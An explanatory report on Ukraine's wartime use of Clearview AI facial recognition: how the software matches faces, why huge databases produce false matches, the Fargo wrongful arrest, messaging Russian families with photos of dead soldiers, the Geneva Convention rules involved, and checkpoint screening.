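# Ukraine's wartime use of Clearview AI facial recognition

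## How Clearview came to Ukraine and how it identifies a face

In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian officials began identifying Russian soldiers with facial recognition software from Clearview AI, a New York company that sells it to government agencies. An official uploads a photograph, and the software looks for the same face among billions of pictures that the company has copied from public websites. Ukraine first used it on dead and captured soldiers, and officials wrote to the families of some of the dead. Officials later used it at checkpoints, in criminal cases and to search for abducted children. Much of what the public knows about this comes from Ukrainian officials and the company, who both had reasons to present it favorably.

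### The company before the war

Hoan Ton-That, an Australian programmer, and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview in 2017 with money from investors including Peter Thiel. They built its database by scraping (automatically copying) photographs and data from websites, usually without asking the people shown. By 2018 the company was quietly selling access to government clients. *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*, a November 2023 TIME article by Bergengruen, puts their number at more than 600 law enforcement agencies, including the FBI.

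The secrecy ended in January 2020, when a New York Times investigation revealed the size of the database and the police's use of it. Google, Facebook and other companies demanded that Clearview stop taking their data, and lawsuits followed. When the war began, consumers were suing Clearview in a federal court in Chicago under an Illinois biometric privacy law, according to Dave's March 2022 Reuters story, *Ukraine uses facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers, minister says*. Several countries, including Britain and Australia, had already declared its practices illegal. Clearview said then, and still says, that it gathers only public material, much as Google does.

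Ukraine therefore offered the company a chance to repair its reputation. Ton-That more or less said so when he told Bergengruen that people appreciate the technology only in a crisis. He was chief executive throughout 2022 and 2023, became president in December 2024 and resigned in February 2025, but kept a seat on the board. Amos Kyler now runs the company. Its database has grown from just over 10 billion images in March 2022 to more than 70 billion.

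### Who adopted it, and in what order

Ton-That said the idea came from photographs of captured Russian soldiers, which looked clear enough for his software. He told The Record's *At war with facial recognition* that he asked his advisory board who knew anyone in the Ukrainian government, and Lee Wolosky, a former American diplomat, did. Within days of the invasion, Ton-That wrote to Kyiv offering free access and training. *Facial Recognition Goes to War* (Hill, 2022), in the New York Times, quotes his letter's claim that the app "can instantly identify someone just from a photo". He proposed using it to identify the dead, spot Russian operatives, reunite refugees with their families and expose false posts about the war.

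In early March, Ton-That demonstrated the tool over Zoom to a handful of defence officials. The Ministry of Defence began using it on Saturday 12 March, according to Ton-That in a Reuters report that NDTV carried. The ministry did not answer Reuters' questions, and Ton-That said he did not know exactly what it was using the tool for. IT Pro's *Ukraine given access to Clearview AI's controversial facial recognition tech* added a confirmation, but that also came from Clearview.

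About two weeks after the Zoom call, Ton-That trained 85 members of the National Police through a translator. He told Bergengruen that halfway through the session, one of them shared his screen to show two dead Russian soldiers he had already identified.

On 23 March, Mykhailo Fedorov, then vice prime minister and minister of digital transformation, confirmed to Dave at Reuters and on Telegram that Ukraine was using Clearview to find the social media accounts of dead Russian soldiers. He said the authorities were then messaging the soldiers' relatives, but declined to say how many bodies they had identified.

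Fedorov spoke publicly about Clearview, but his Ministry of Digital Transformation was only one of several agencies using it. The fullest account of early use comes from the Ministry of Internal Affairs, whose deputy minister, Leonid Tymchenko, tried the software on pictures of Russian soldiers that he had found on Telegram. The same ministry oversaw a Telegram channel that showed unidentified dead and captured men to their relatives. By the time Ton-That spoke to The Record, six agencies, including the National Police, had logins. The Ministry of Digital Transformation told The Record that it was also using Clearview to inform families.

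Fedorov has since left the government. He became defence minister on 14 January 2026 (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Mykhailo Fedorov highlights 22 key achievements of the Ministry of Defence*), and President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him six months later in a reshuffle (Vakulina, *Zelenskyy dismisses Ukraine’s popular Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov*, 2026). In late August he agreed to advise Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, while continuing his own projects in Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Mykhailo Fedorov, fired as Ukraine's defense minister, agrees to become an advisor* (2026).

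### From a photograph to a name

Clearview's algorithm is proprietary, but the general method is public. Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023) describe it for two well-known systems, FaceNet and ArcFace, in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*. The software first finds the face in the photograph, crops the picture tightly around it and shrinks the crop to a standard size, 160 by 160 pixels in the paper. A neural network then converts the crop into a face template, a list of numbers that represents the face (128 numbers in FaceNet, 512 in ArcFace). The network has been trained so that templates from two pictures of the same person are closer together than templates from pictures of different people.

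To compare two faces, then, the software compares two lists of numbers. A common measure is the cosine similarity of templates *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity score between two faces runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer likeness. A phone makes one such comparison when it unlocks for its owner. Clearview runs a one-to-many search, scoring the uploaded face against every face in its database. It discards pictures that score below a threshold and returns the rest as ranked candidates, each with a link to the page where the company found it.

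The software returns only that list, so a person has to read the linked pages to find a name. In Tymchenko's trials the links led to pages with a soldier's name, home town and social media profile. An investigator can then look for something other than the face that ties the profile to the body or the prisoner, such as Ton-That's example of a tattoo that also appears in the online pictures. This guards against mistaking a stranger who looks similar for the right person, and against taking the name from somebody else's page, since people also post pictures of their friends and brothers.

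Clearview can identify a man only if its database has a picture of him, so its images from VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, were important. Richard Bassed, who heads forensic medicine at Monash University in Australia, told Dave that fingerprints, dental records and DNA remain the usual ways of confirming who someone is. Each needs a sample from before death, and an army rarely has such samples from enemy soldiers, but Clearview had their photographs. By the company's count, more than 2 billion of its 10 billion images came from VKontakte. Ton-That told Bergengruen that a state has DNA and fingerprints for its own citizens, "but you don't have a database of your enemies." Wolosky claimed that the VKontakte pictures also made Clearview more comprehensive than PimEyes, a face search engine open to anyone, which people were already using on photographs from the war.

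### Why a large database produces wrong faces

The size that makes the database useful also multiplies errors. An illustration with invented rates shows by how much. Suppose that pictures of two different people pass the threshold once in every ten million comparisons. That sounds very accurate. A search of two billion images nevertheless returns about 200 false matches, results that link the face to the wrong person:

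2,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 200

With a rate of one in a billion, the same search returns about two.

If the database holds one picture of the soldier and the search finds it, he is one of 201 candidates at the looser rate and one of three at the stricter. Ranking the candidates helps, because a man's own photograph will usually score higher than a stranger's. But if he never had a photograph online, every candidate is wrong and a stranger still ranks first. The investigator may not be able to tell this from the list.

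The calculation makes the system look better than it is in one respect, because it treats false matches as random when they are more common among people who look alike. Norman and colleagues tested this with a digital version of a police line-up, in which FaceNet had to match a photograph to the correct face out of six. When the five decoys were the most similar faces in the dataset, FaceNet chose correctly 75.5% of the time. With less similar decoys, it chose correctly 94.9% of the time. Two billion pictures from a mostly Russian network will include many young men who resemble any given young Russian soldier.

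A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more of the correct ones. The increase in missed matches is small with a clear portrait but grows as the photograph gets worse, and battlefield photographs are often bad.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Clearview says that its algorithm identifies people with 99.85% accuracy, a figure it takes from a test on police mugshots by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The figure measures how often a search finds a person whose picture is in the collection, and about 15 in 10,000 such searches fail. It does not cover searches for people whose picture is missing, for whom every candidate is wrong.

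NIST's tests are still much better evidence than what the company offered before. In 2020 Clearview claimed accuracy of 98.6%, 99.6% and 100% at various times, based on tests by people connected with it. In autumn 2021 it submitted its algorithm to NIST's one-to-one test, which measures how well an algorithm can tell whether two photographs show the same person, and placed among the top ten of about 300. Ton-That spoke of "greater than 99 percent accuracy across all demographics" and promised to enter the one-to-many test, as Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle* reported. Clearview soon did so, and Biometric Update's *Clearview joins leaders in NIST face biometrics accuracy testing* placed it among the leaders, with the Chinese firm SenseTime first.

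Clearview has fallen behind the most accurate developers. NIST's report card on the company's second one-to-many algorithm compares its results with those of the most accurate entry, which came from another developer. In August 2026, the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest round. Clearview's software is still good by industry standards, and the quality of its algorithm is not the main reason to doubt its matches in Ukraine.

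The better reason is that none of the photo collections used in these tests consists of dead people. The 2018 round, reported in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018), relied mainly on 26.6 million "reasonably well controlled live photos" of 12.3 million people. The next round, described in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, used frontal mugshots, profile views, webcam pictures and "wild" images. The report card on Clearview adds visa photographs and pictures from border crossings.

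NIST's test collections are also far smaller than Clearview's. The report card plots results for mugshot collections of up to about ten million, with the threshold set so that only 0.3% of searches for someone not in the collection return a match. That is roughly three false matches in ten billion comparisons. At the same rate, searching two billion images for someone not among them would return an average of 0.6 false matches, and nearly half of such searches would return at least one. This is a crude extrapolation, since developers can tighten the threshold as a collection grows. But it suggests that a score on ten million mugshots is weak evidence of how accurate a search of a collection two hundred times larger would be.

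Harder pictures also lower accuracy. FaceNet and ArcFace had scored 95% to 99% in earlier tests. On the line-up task with real faces, Norman and colleagues measured 73.1% for FaceNet and 82.7% for ArcFace, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They then used computer-generated faces to vary the conditions. The combination of sunglasses or a mask, a turned head and low light lowered FaceNet's score to 63.1%, while ArcFace scored 88.4%. Both systems are older than the algorithms Clearview submitted to NIST, so these results don't estimate Clearview's error rate. The gap between the two systems suggests that better software loses less accuracy on a bad photograph, though it still loses some.

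### Faces of the dead

Facial features grow progressively more distorted from around 48 hours after death, according to the Lieber Institute's *Necrometrics and Contextualising Human Remains in Armed Conflict* (2025), and scavengers and exposure to open air damage them further. Bassed, who has researched facial recognition on the dead, said clouded eyes, injuries and the lack of expression could make it unreliable. The US Armed Forces Medical Examiner System told Dave that it had not adopted automated facial recognition, because forensic specialists do not generally accept it.

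Ton-That was more confident in his letter, writing that his database could identify the dead more easily than fingerprints and worked even on damaged faces. Reuters found that the research was divided. Work for the US Department of Energy had shown that decomposition made the technology less effective, while a 2021 conference paper reported promising results.

Tymchenko's experience gives Ton-That limited support. He told Bergengruen that the software seemed to return an exact hit for every Russian soldier he tried. It was "often" successful with grainy pictures of the dead, some with closed eyes or partly burned faces. "Every day we identified hundreds of Russians who came to Ukraine with weapons," he said. There is no reason to think he invented this. The technology could plausibly identify a recent body with a mostly intact face, and a profile full of pictures in uniform corroborates a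 match.

But he was describing hits, and a hit looks the same to the user whether or not it is correct. Measuring how often the software was wrong would require identifying a set of bodies independently, by DNA or dental records, and counting the disagreements. Tymchenko gave no such count. Fedorov came closer to a check when he told Reuters that families had claimed a "high" percentage of the men identified, but he gave no number, and Reuters could not confirm his statement.

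### The conditions of use, and an arrest in Fargo

Ton-That told Reuters that nobody should use Clearview as the sole source of identification, and that he would not want anyone to use it in violation of the Geneva Conventions, the treaties on humane treatment in war. He told The Record that the company trains users and checks that each one is a government official. Users confirm their device when they log in, and must enter a case number and a type of crime before searching. An administrator in each agency can see who searched and why, and can close accounts. Ton-That said Clearview can also cut off a whole agency, but would do so only for egregious abuse, and had not revoked any Ukrainian access at the time of the interview.

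These controls deal mostly with misuse. A case number shows that an officer had a reason to search, and an audit may catch one who did not, but neither shows whether Clearview matched the right person. The safeguard against a wrong match is the rule that a match cannot be the sole proof of identity, and its strength depends on what an investigator accepts as further proof.

An American case shows how the rule can fail. Investigators in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from other people's bank accounts. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from an ID through Clearview, and the search flagged Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. US marshals arrested her on 14 July 2025 in front of four children she was babysitting, according to A&E (2026). Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota.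 Bank records put her more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the crimes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. She spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

The case became national news in March 2026, when the Fargo police admitted what had gone wrong but declined to apologise, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). The chief, Dave Zibolski, said that Clearview had "identified a potential suspect with similar features to Angela Lipps." His wording makes the match sound like a lead, which is how the company wants police to treat it. A Fargo detective also checked the match, writing in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to PPC Land's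 *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. But the software had picked her out of billions of pictures because her face resembled the suspect's, so a second look was almost certain to find a resemblance and added almost no new evidence. Nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest.

The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* includes Lipps in its list of wrongful arrests, which covers police use of facial recognition in general. A list of known mistakes can't be used to calculate an error rate, and none of these arrests took place in a war. The Fargo case shows that Clearview can produce a false match even from an ID photograph, which is far easier to match than a burned face, and that trained police can then mistake the likeness for confirmation. Bank records eventually cleared Lipps. Checking a match for an unnamed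 body in Ukraine would require a DNA sample or dental records from Russia, and officials must decide which family to contact before they can ask for either.

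## Identifying dead and captured soldiers and telling their families

Identifying a dead soldier, telling his family, and sending them a picture of his body can each happen without the others, but press reports on Clearview in Ukraine often treat them as one act. Ukraine was publishing pictures of captured and dead Russians about two weeks before its Ministry of Defence began using Clearview, partly because it did not know the names of many of the dead. The law requires armies to try to identify the dead, provides an official route for telling families, and restricts the use of pictures.

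### Who contacted the families

The earliest effort to inform families was Look for Your Own (*Ishchi svoikh* in Russian), a website and Telegram channel that the Ministry of Internal Affairs opened on 27 February 2022, three days after the invasion began. The ministry used it to post photographs, videos and documents of Russian prisoners and dead. The web address, 200rf.com, referred to "Cargo 200", the Soviet military code for bodies flown home from Afghanistan. Russia's internet regulator blocked the website within a day, but the Telegram channel stayed online. Viktor Andrusiv, an adviser to the interior minister, managed the project. He wrote in *The “Look for Your Own” Project* that by early March the channel had 700,000 subscribers, 90% of them in Russia. Russian families had sent more than 12,000 requests, and the project had given relatives information about 217 prisoners and dead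 soldiers.

Those 217 cases came before Clearview was in use. Most of the prisoners in the videos gave their names, the security services and police supplied lists of captives, and relatives could recognise a face on the channel. Staff also found some families through social media. Clearview made it possible to identify a man who could not speak and whom nobody had recognised.

Fedorov's Ministry of Digital Transformation also sent messages. In May 2022 he told Sara Sidner, in a report for CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360 Degrees* (2022), that the ministry had identified about 300 dead soldiers using several techniques, of which facial recognition was the most effective. It then wrote to the soldiers' friends and relatives. Sidner said the messages often included gruesome photographs and asked why. Fedorov explained the purpose and did not dispute her description, so volunteers were not the only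 ones sending such photographs.

The volunteers belonged to the IT Army, a force of hackers and activists that Fedorov called up in February 2022. A Telegram video described their method, which Quay recounts in *Ukraine uses facial recognition to send photos of dead Russian soldiers*. Someone photographs a body, and software looks for the man's social media accounts and for friends or relatives who appear in pictures with him. The volunteers then send one of those people news of the death and a photograph of the corpse. They claimed to have identified 582 "abandoned corpses" this way and informed the relatives.

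Press reports said the volunteers used Clearview, but it is unclear how they got access, since the company says it lets only government officials use its service. Officials may have run the searches for the volunteers or shared their logins, or the volunteers may have used another face search engine.

Later in 2022 the Ministry of Internal Affairs launched Poter.net ("No Losses"), a database of dead soldiers that Russians can search by name. Bergengruen wrote that it had more than 71,000 names by 13 November 2023 and that Clearview had helped to identify them. Media Center Ukraine's *Over 72,000 russian casualties in Ukraine identified by Poter.NET online platform* (2024) describes how more than 50 cadets and employees collected names from Russian-language social networks and Telegram channels, with at least two sources and supporting screenshots for each. Such posts may already name the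 dead soldier, which would make a face search unnecessary. Neither account gives the number of entries that began with a face search, so the size of the database doesn't show how much Clearview contributed.

### Courtesy and propaganda

Fedorov gave two reasons for contacting families. He told Dave that it was "a courtesy to the mothers of those soldiers", who would learn of the deaths and could come for the bodies. According to an AFP report in the Taipei Times (2022), he wrote on Telegram that one purpose was to "dispel the myth of a 'special operation'", the Kremlin's name for the war. On CNN he put the political aim first and the return of bodies second.

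A government can sincerely want both to inform families as a courtesy and to counter Russian propaganda, but these aims call for different messages. Families need a reliable identification and a practical way to recover the body, while a campaign against propaganda is more effective if it shocks people and reaches as many of them as possible. A photograph of the corpse suits the campaign better, but it also has some use to the family, because parents have little reason to believe an unsupported message from the enemy.

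Both reasons were somewhat plausible because Russia was secretive about its losses. It had announced 498 deaths on 2 March 2022 and had not updated the figure when Fedorov spoke to Dave three weeks later. By then, Ukraine claimed to have killed about 15,000 Russians. Russia issued a new figure on 25 March. By later that spring, independent media had used social media and local news to count more than twice as many deaths, according to The Moscow Times' *Amid Official Silence, Russian Soldiers’ Families Get Answers From the Enemy*. When Dave asked the Kremlin about Clearview, a spokesperson said it knew nothing of this and complained of "too many fakes coming out of Ukraine."

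Fedorov said that families had claimed a "high" percentage of the identified men. It seems unlikely that many collected the bodies, though his statement is sometimes taken to mean that. Relatives claimed a body by filling in an online form, and Fedorov gave Dave no details of how Ukraine returned the dead. Two months later he told CNN that 80% of the families' answers were threats to come and kill Ukrainians or statements that Ukrainians deserved what was happening to them. Only some of the others wanted to fetch a body. This could be consistent with his earlier statement, since a family may send abuse and still file a claim.

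CNN filmed Russian corpses in a refrigerated train car, where they were to stay until the two armies exchanged their dead. According to Meduza's *The person is gone, but their watch is still counting time* (2023), even by late 2023 reports on official exchanges often mentioned only hundreds of bodies, while thousands of people remained unaccounted for.

### Why 582 out of 8,600 is not a success rate

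In April 2022 the Washington Post published the two numbers that people most often cite about the programme. Ukrainian officials had run more than 8,600 Clearview searches in about the first 50 days of the war, and the IT Army said that it had informed 582 families, as Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Ukraine using facial recognition to identify dead Russians, contact families* (2022) relayed. Other outlets soon joined the numbers together. The Daily Beast's *Facial-ID Tech Being Used to Send Russian Moms Photos* reported that the group had scanned around 8,600 dead soldiers and identified more than 580, which would be a success rate of about 7%:

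582 / 8,600 ≈ 0.068

This calculation is wrong because the two numbers measure different things. The 8,600 are searches by officials, who also looked for prisoners and for soldiers suspected of looting. They could search for the same man several times with different photographs. The 582 are dead men whose families the IT Army says it informed. A search that identified a prisoner, or a dead man whose relatives nobody contacted, would count towards the 8,600 but not the 582. The volunteers may also have identified some men through searches outside the 8,600. Fedorov gave a count of about 300 in May, lower than the IT Army's in April, which suggests that there was no common tally.

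The true success rate could therefore be much higher or lower than 7%. The number of messages also doesn't measure the number of correct matches, since a false match can lead to a message too.

### Dissent or backlash

The IT Army hoped to turn mothers against the war. Its video claimed that Russian mothers had stopped the first Chechen war in the 1990s and called on Russians to "stop killing your children now." Military analysts warned that the messages could instead harden families' support for the war, according to IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022).

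The IT Army's video included what the group presented as chats with relatives reacting in disbelief and horror. The Moscow Times reported on Artysh Namchal, a soldier from Siberia. A journalist in Ukraine had been looking for his family, and the Russian blogger who found them understood that he was a prisoner. A month later, a photograph of what appeared to be his mangled body spread on social media. Ukrainian accounts posted news of his death on the VKontakte page of his recording studio, one of them with a taunt, and messaged people on his friends list. One account told a recipient that it was on a "family-finding mission" and attached the photograph. The newspaper could not confirm whether he was dead.

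Another mother heard from a Ukrainian woman who had found her son's phone book in a town the Russians had just left. The family feared he was dead but learned a few days later that he was alive. The mother said the experience strengthened their hatred of the Russian government, though they had opposed the invasion from the start.

None of these accounts measures whether the messages changed anyone's view of the war. Fedorov's 80% is the closest figure, but it covers only the families who replied. Many families didn't reply, according to the blogger, Vasiliy Matenov, because they feared trouble with the authorities or the military had told them to do nothing. Grateful families had more reason to stay silent than angry ones, so angry families were probably overrepresented among the replies. An angry reply also doesn't show a change of mind, since the family may have supported the war all along.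 A better test would compare families who received a message with similar families who learned of a death another way.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs has claimed that Poter.net had a military effect, saying that the number of Russians who let themselves be captured had risen significantly since its launch, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Internal Ministry identifies over 61,000 Russian occupiers who died in Ukraine* (2023). The ministry gave no figures, and a rise could have had many other causes at the front.

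In spring 2026, families of missing soldiers in Russia's Yaroslavl region started an initiative called The Missing Regiment, JAMnews reported. They demand that the Russian state find the men it sent to the front and tell relatives what happened to them. The report does not connect the group to the Ukrainian messages four years earlier.

### What the law requires for the dead

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, obliges armies to help identify the enemy's dead. Under Article 16 of the First Geneva Convention, each side must, before disposing of the bodies, record any details that may help identify them, according to *Humanity after life* (2025) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The main reason for such duties is families' right to know what happened to their relatives. Grote (2025), in *Data and the dead*, finds that right in Article 32 of Additional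 Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Conventions.

The lawyers Jan-Phillip Graf and Jannik Neumann applied these rules to Clearview in Völkerrechtsblog's *Between Accuracy and Dignity* (2022). They also cite Article 33 of the Protocol for a duty to search for, identify and recover the dead. This slightly overstates the article, which requires the parties only to "endeavour to agree" on arrangements for teams to do this, according to the text in Every Casualty Counts' *Geneva Conventions provisions for missing persons and remains*. But their argument works with Article 16 alone.

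Graf and Neumann conclude that Article 16 allows facial recognition, although the technology did not exist when states wrote the Geneva Conventions in 1949. The official commentary treats the article's list of identifying details as illustrative and advises states to record too much rather than too little. For prisoners who can't say who they are, the Third Geneva Convention calls for "all possible means" of identification. Searching for a face also does no harm to the body. They suggest that states may have a duty to use such software where feasible, but they would use it only as an additional aid because of false matches.

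Graf and Neumann object to the IT Army's messages to the families of dead Russians. Under Article 16, Ukraine should send what it learns about a dead Russian to Russia's information bureau, an office that each side in a war keeps for news of prisoners and casualties. Ukraine can send this through its own bureau or through the Central Tracing Agency, the part of the Red Cross that traces people lost in war. The Russian bureau or the agency then informs the next of kin. Graf and Neumann found nothing in the Conventions, their commentaries or state practice about an army contacting the enemy's families directly or sending them pictures of corpses. They infer that the procedure exists to give relatives accurate news without unnecessary pain, and that the IT Army's messages contradicted it.

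Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The European Court of Human Rights has found violations when people saw a relative die, but only where the death itself amounted to torture. Graf and Neumann think a photograph probably doesn't meet that standard. They see a stronger case under Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life, which also protects a person's psychological integrity. They argue that deliberately showing someone a relative's mutilated corpse as part of an information war damages that integrity, and that neither Ukrainian nor international law provides a basis for doing so.

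This account of the harm is persuasive, but it is less certain that a court would accept the claim. Graf and Neumann know of no sufficiently similar ruling, and they leave aside problems of evidence and jurisdiction. The Convention protects people within a state's jurisdiction, and a mother in Siberia who reads a message from Kyiv may be outside Ukraine's. The evidence, at least against the state, is stronger than their article suggests. They relied on unconfirmed reports about the IT Army, but Fedorov had already discussed his own ministry's photographs on CNN.

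### Prisoners and "public curiosity"

Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention requires captors to protect prisoners from "insults and public curiosity". *Visual representation of armed conflict-related deaths and the evolving standards* (Santini, 2025) explains that the Red Cross's 2020 commentary applies this to any published image that makes a prisoner identifiable, even if the image is not insulting and the publisher means no harm. The commentary makes an exception for a compelling public interest, but the threshold is high. The rule also covers prisoners who have died. *Shielding prisoners of war from public curiosity* (Mahnad, 2022), written by a Red Cross lawyer after news reports about prisoners and dead soldiers, asked the media to show restraint.

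VanLandingham (2023) argues in the Syracuse Law Review that the Red Cross is wrong about Ukraine and presents the law it would like as the law that exists. In VanLandingham's view, a government may publish images of identifiable prisoners as long as the images are not humiliating, and armies have long used such images lawfully to influence the enemy.

Article 13 does not cover a soldier who died in battle, because he was never a prisoner. But Article 34 of the Protocol requires respect for the remains of the dead. Grote notes that, according to the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, this respect includes protection from public curiosity, and concludes that posting pictures of the dead online without anonymising them would expose them to such curiosity.

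Andrusiv replied to such criticism in March 2022, after the Washington Post suggested that Look for Your Own might violate the Geneva Conventions. He wrote that it served an "exclusively humanitarian function". He said the ministry had tried to arrange exchanges of prisoners and bodies, but Russian commanders expected to win within days and did not feel they needed their men back. The prisoners had no phones, and many of their social media pages had disappeared. After some debate, staff published pictures of the unnamed dead so that relatives might recognise them. He added that the ministry had issued instructions based on the Conventions, and acknowledged that a public database might seem controversial.

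His reply is strongest for the unnamed dead, because families could not identify a body from a picture that hid the face, and the ministry did not yet have Clearview. It is weaker for prisoners who could give their names, since staff could have contacted their families without showing the prisoners to 700,000 subscribers. Andrusiv also wrote that in most of the videos the prisoners "in a few words convey their attitude toward the war." Families did not need to hear those views to learn that their sons were alive, and including them is hard to reconcile with an exclusively humanitarian purpose. If the Red Cross reads Article 13 correctly, many of the videos probably violated it. VanLandingham's reading would allow those that did not humiliate the prisoner.

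Officials have less reason to publish a photo of even a dead soldier's face if they can use Clearview to find his name and family privately.

### A correct match and a message without a photograph

Suppose a lawful Clearview search correctly identifies a dead soldier whose family has heard nothing from Moscow. A Ukrainian official writes privately to his mother with his name, where he died and how to claim his body, and attaches no photograph. The message exposes nobody to public curiosity, and most of Graf and Neumann's argument under Article 8 no longer applies, because it depends on the trauma of seeing the corpse. Their objection that the news should go through the information bureaux still applies.

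That objection carries less weight if families hear nothing through official channels. Andrii Yusov of Ukrainian military intelligence said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine launches “I want to find” project to aid families* that in some cases Ukraine had returned soldiers' bodies to Russia without their relatives hearing anything. Yusov has an interest in saying so, but Russian court records also show that many families lack answers. By early December 2025 there were 88,000 known claims to have soldiers declared dead or missing, according to Mediazona's *How many Russian soldiers died in the war with Ukraine* (2026). Military units were filing thousands a week, because going to court is much easier than finding and returning a body.

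If Ukraine reports the death through the official route and also messages the soldier's mother, the message is probably lawful. It supports her right to know, and none of the rules that Graf and Neumann cite expressly forbids it. If Ukraine only messages her, it fails in its duty to forward the information through the official route, however kind the wording.

The official cannot be sure of the match without other evidence, such as documents found on the body. The mother cannot easily check the message either, so the official could offer a photograph and let her decide whether to see it. Contact may also put her at risk, since JAMnews reported that the Russian authorities have accused relatives who organise of cooperating with Ukrainian intelligence. The researcher Juan Espindola objects to distressing families on moral grounds, and his objection may still apply even if the message is lawful.

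Ukraine has since built a service that avoids some of these problems by waiting for relatives to ask. The service, I Want to Find, opened in January 2024 and gives Russians information about soldiers who are prisoners, missing or dead, including men whose remains Ukraine has identified, according to the Coordination Headquarters for the Treatment of Prisoners of War. By November 2025 it had received 144,000 requests and confirmed that 3,017 men were in captivity, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's missing army*. In 2026, more than 15% of requests concerned soldiers under 25, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian project says every seventh search request for missing Russian soldier* (2026). Relatives who don't know about the service, or are afraid to use it, still depend on Moscow for news.

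## From the battlefield to checkpoints, courts and missing children

The messages to Russian families drew most of the attention, but Ukrainian officials were already searching for the faces of living people too. *Seeing Through the Fog of War* summarises emails that the National Police sent to the New York Times in early April 2022. The police said officers had matched a dead soldier to pictures on Odnoklassniki, another Russian social network. They had also identified prisoners of war and checked the identities of civilians travelling inside Ukraine.

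A wrong match can bring grief to the wrong family when the person is dead and lead to wrongful detention when the person is alive, so what officials did after each match matters a great deal.

### The growth figures

| Date | Agencies | Users | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2022 | 5 | about 200 accounts | over 5,000 |
| Later in 2022 | 6 | about 400 investigators | not given |
| April 2023 | 14 | not given | not given |
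| November 2023 | 18 | over 1,500 officials | at least 350,000 |

The New York Times published the earliest figures, which IAPP's *Facial recognition use amid Russian invasion of Ukraine raises privacy concerns* (2022) repeated. They probably came from Clearview, which creates the accounts and can count the searches. The Record reported the figures for later in 2022. Ton-That gave the figure of 14 agencies in an interview, Ukrinform's *Clearview CEO Hoan Ton-That* (2023). Bergengruen reported the figures for November 2023 and attributed the number of searches to the company. That number averages about 17,500 searches a month over 20 months, roughly three times the rate in the first few weeks.

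Bergengruen also wrote that Clearview had helped officials identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials who took part in the invasion. The number follows a quotation from Tymchenko, the deputy interior minister, but the article does not give a source for it.

The ratio of 230,000 Russians identified to 350,000 searches, about 66%, isn't a success rate, because officials may search for one man several times, as with the 8,600 searches of 2022. The 350,000 also include searches for Ukrainians without papers and for missing children, none of whom could count towards the 230,000. It's also unclear what an official had to do before counting someone as identified. Some may have confirmed the name with documents or a witness, while others may have accepted a convincing profile.

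Nobody has published a count of wrong identifications. If 1% of the 230,000 were wrong (an invented rate), Ukraine would have linked about 2,300 people to an invasion they took no part in, or mistaken them for others who did. Ukrinform asked Ton-That whether the software had ever misidentified someone. He repeated the 99.85% accuracy figure and said that even when the first identification was wrong, Clearview still helped to find the right person. He thereby acknowledged that errors happen, but did not say how often or how long they take to correct.

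The State Border Guard Service said in April 2023 that its officers had identified more than 10,000 people with Clearview, according to Ukrinform's *Facial recognition tool helps Ukraine identify war criminals*. The Ministry of Internal Affairs of Ukraine's *CEO of the American company Clearview AI, whose product identified invaders* (2023) gives a longer list of who they were. It includes Russian soldiers, propagandists, collaborators and people who took children to Russia, but also captured Ukrainian citizens and people involved in "criminal and administrative offenses". The total therefore includes both people Ukraine wanted to rescue and people it wanted to arrest, and the ministry did not break it down.

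### Checkpoints and people without papers

A Clearview adviser suggested vetting people at checkpoints when the company first offered its software to Ukraine, according to Biometric Update. Officials later told Bergengruen that they had used it at checkpoints to detect infiltrators. Ton-That told Ukrinform of people who had moved between regions on fake IDs. To check for this, an officer photographs the traveller and looks at the pages Clearview returns. If they show the same face under another name, the officer has a reason to ask more questions.

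In March 2022, Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York advocacy group, warned in an interview with Reuters that facial recognition could misidentify people at checkpoints and in battle. He said a mismatch could lead to civilian deaths, much as police use had led to unfair arrests.

The arithmetic of checkpoints supports him. Suppose that officers search for 10,000 travellers, of whom ten are infiltrators, and that they catch all ten but wrongly flag 1% of the others. They will stop about 100 innocent people:

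9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only about one in eleven of the people they stop will be an infiltrator. These rates are invented too, but the result comes from infiltrators being a small proportion of travellers, which is surely true. Officers at a checkpoint also have only minutes to check a match, while a detective may have weeks.

Ton-That described much the same danger to The Record, saying that someone might photograph a person, decide he was a Russian traitor and detain him on incorrect information. He responded that trained investigators should do the searching. Clearview requires users to enter a case number and a type of crime before a search. That requirement is a poor fit for a checkpoint, where most people are not suspects, and Ton-That did not explain how officers there met it.

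Neither Bergengruen nor Ukrinform reports a wrongful detention or a death caused by a false match at a checkpoint, but this is only weak evidence that none happened. Both accounts of the checkpoints come from people who use or sell the software, and a traveller held by soldiers for a few hours may never learn that a face search was the reason. Officials have not said how many people they searched for at checkpoints, or how many they detained or released.

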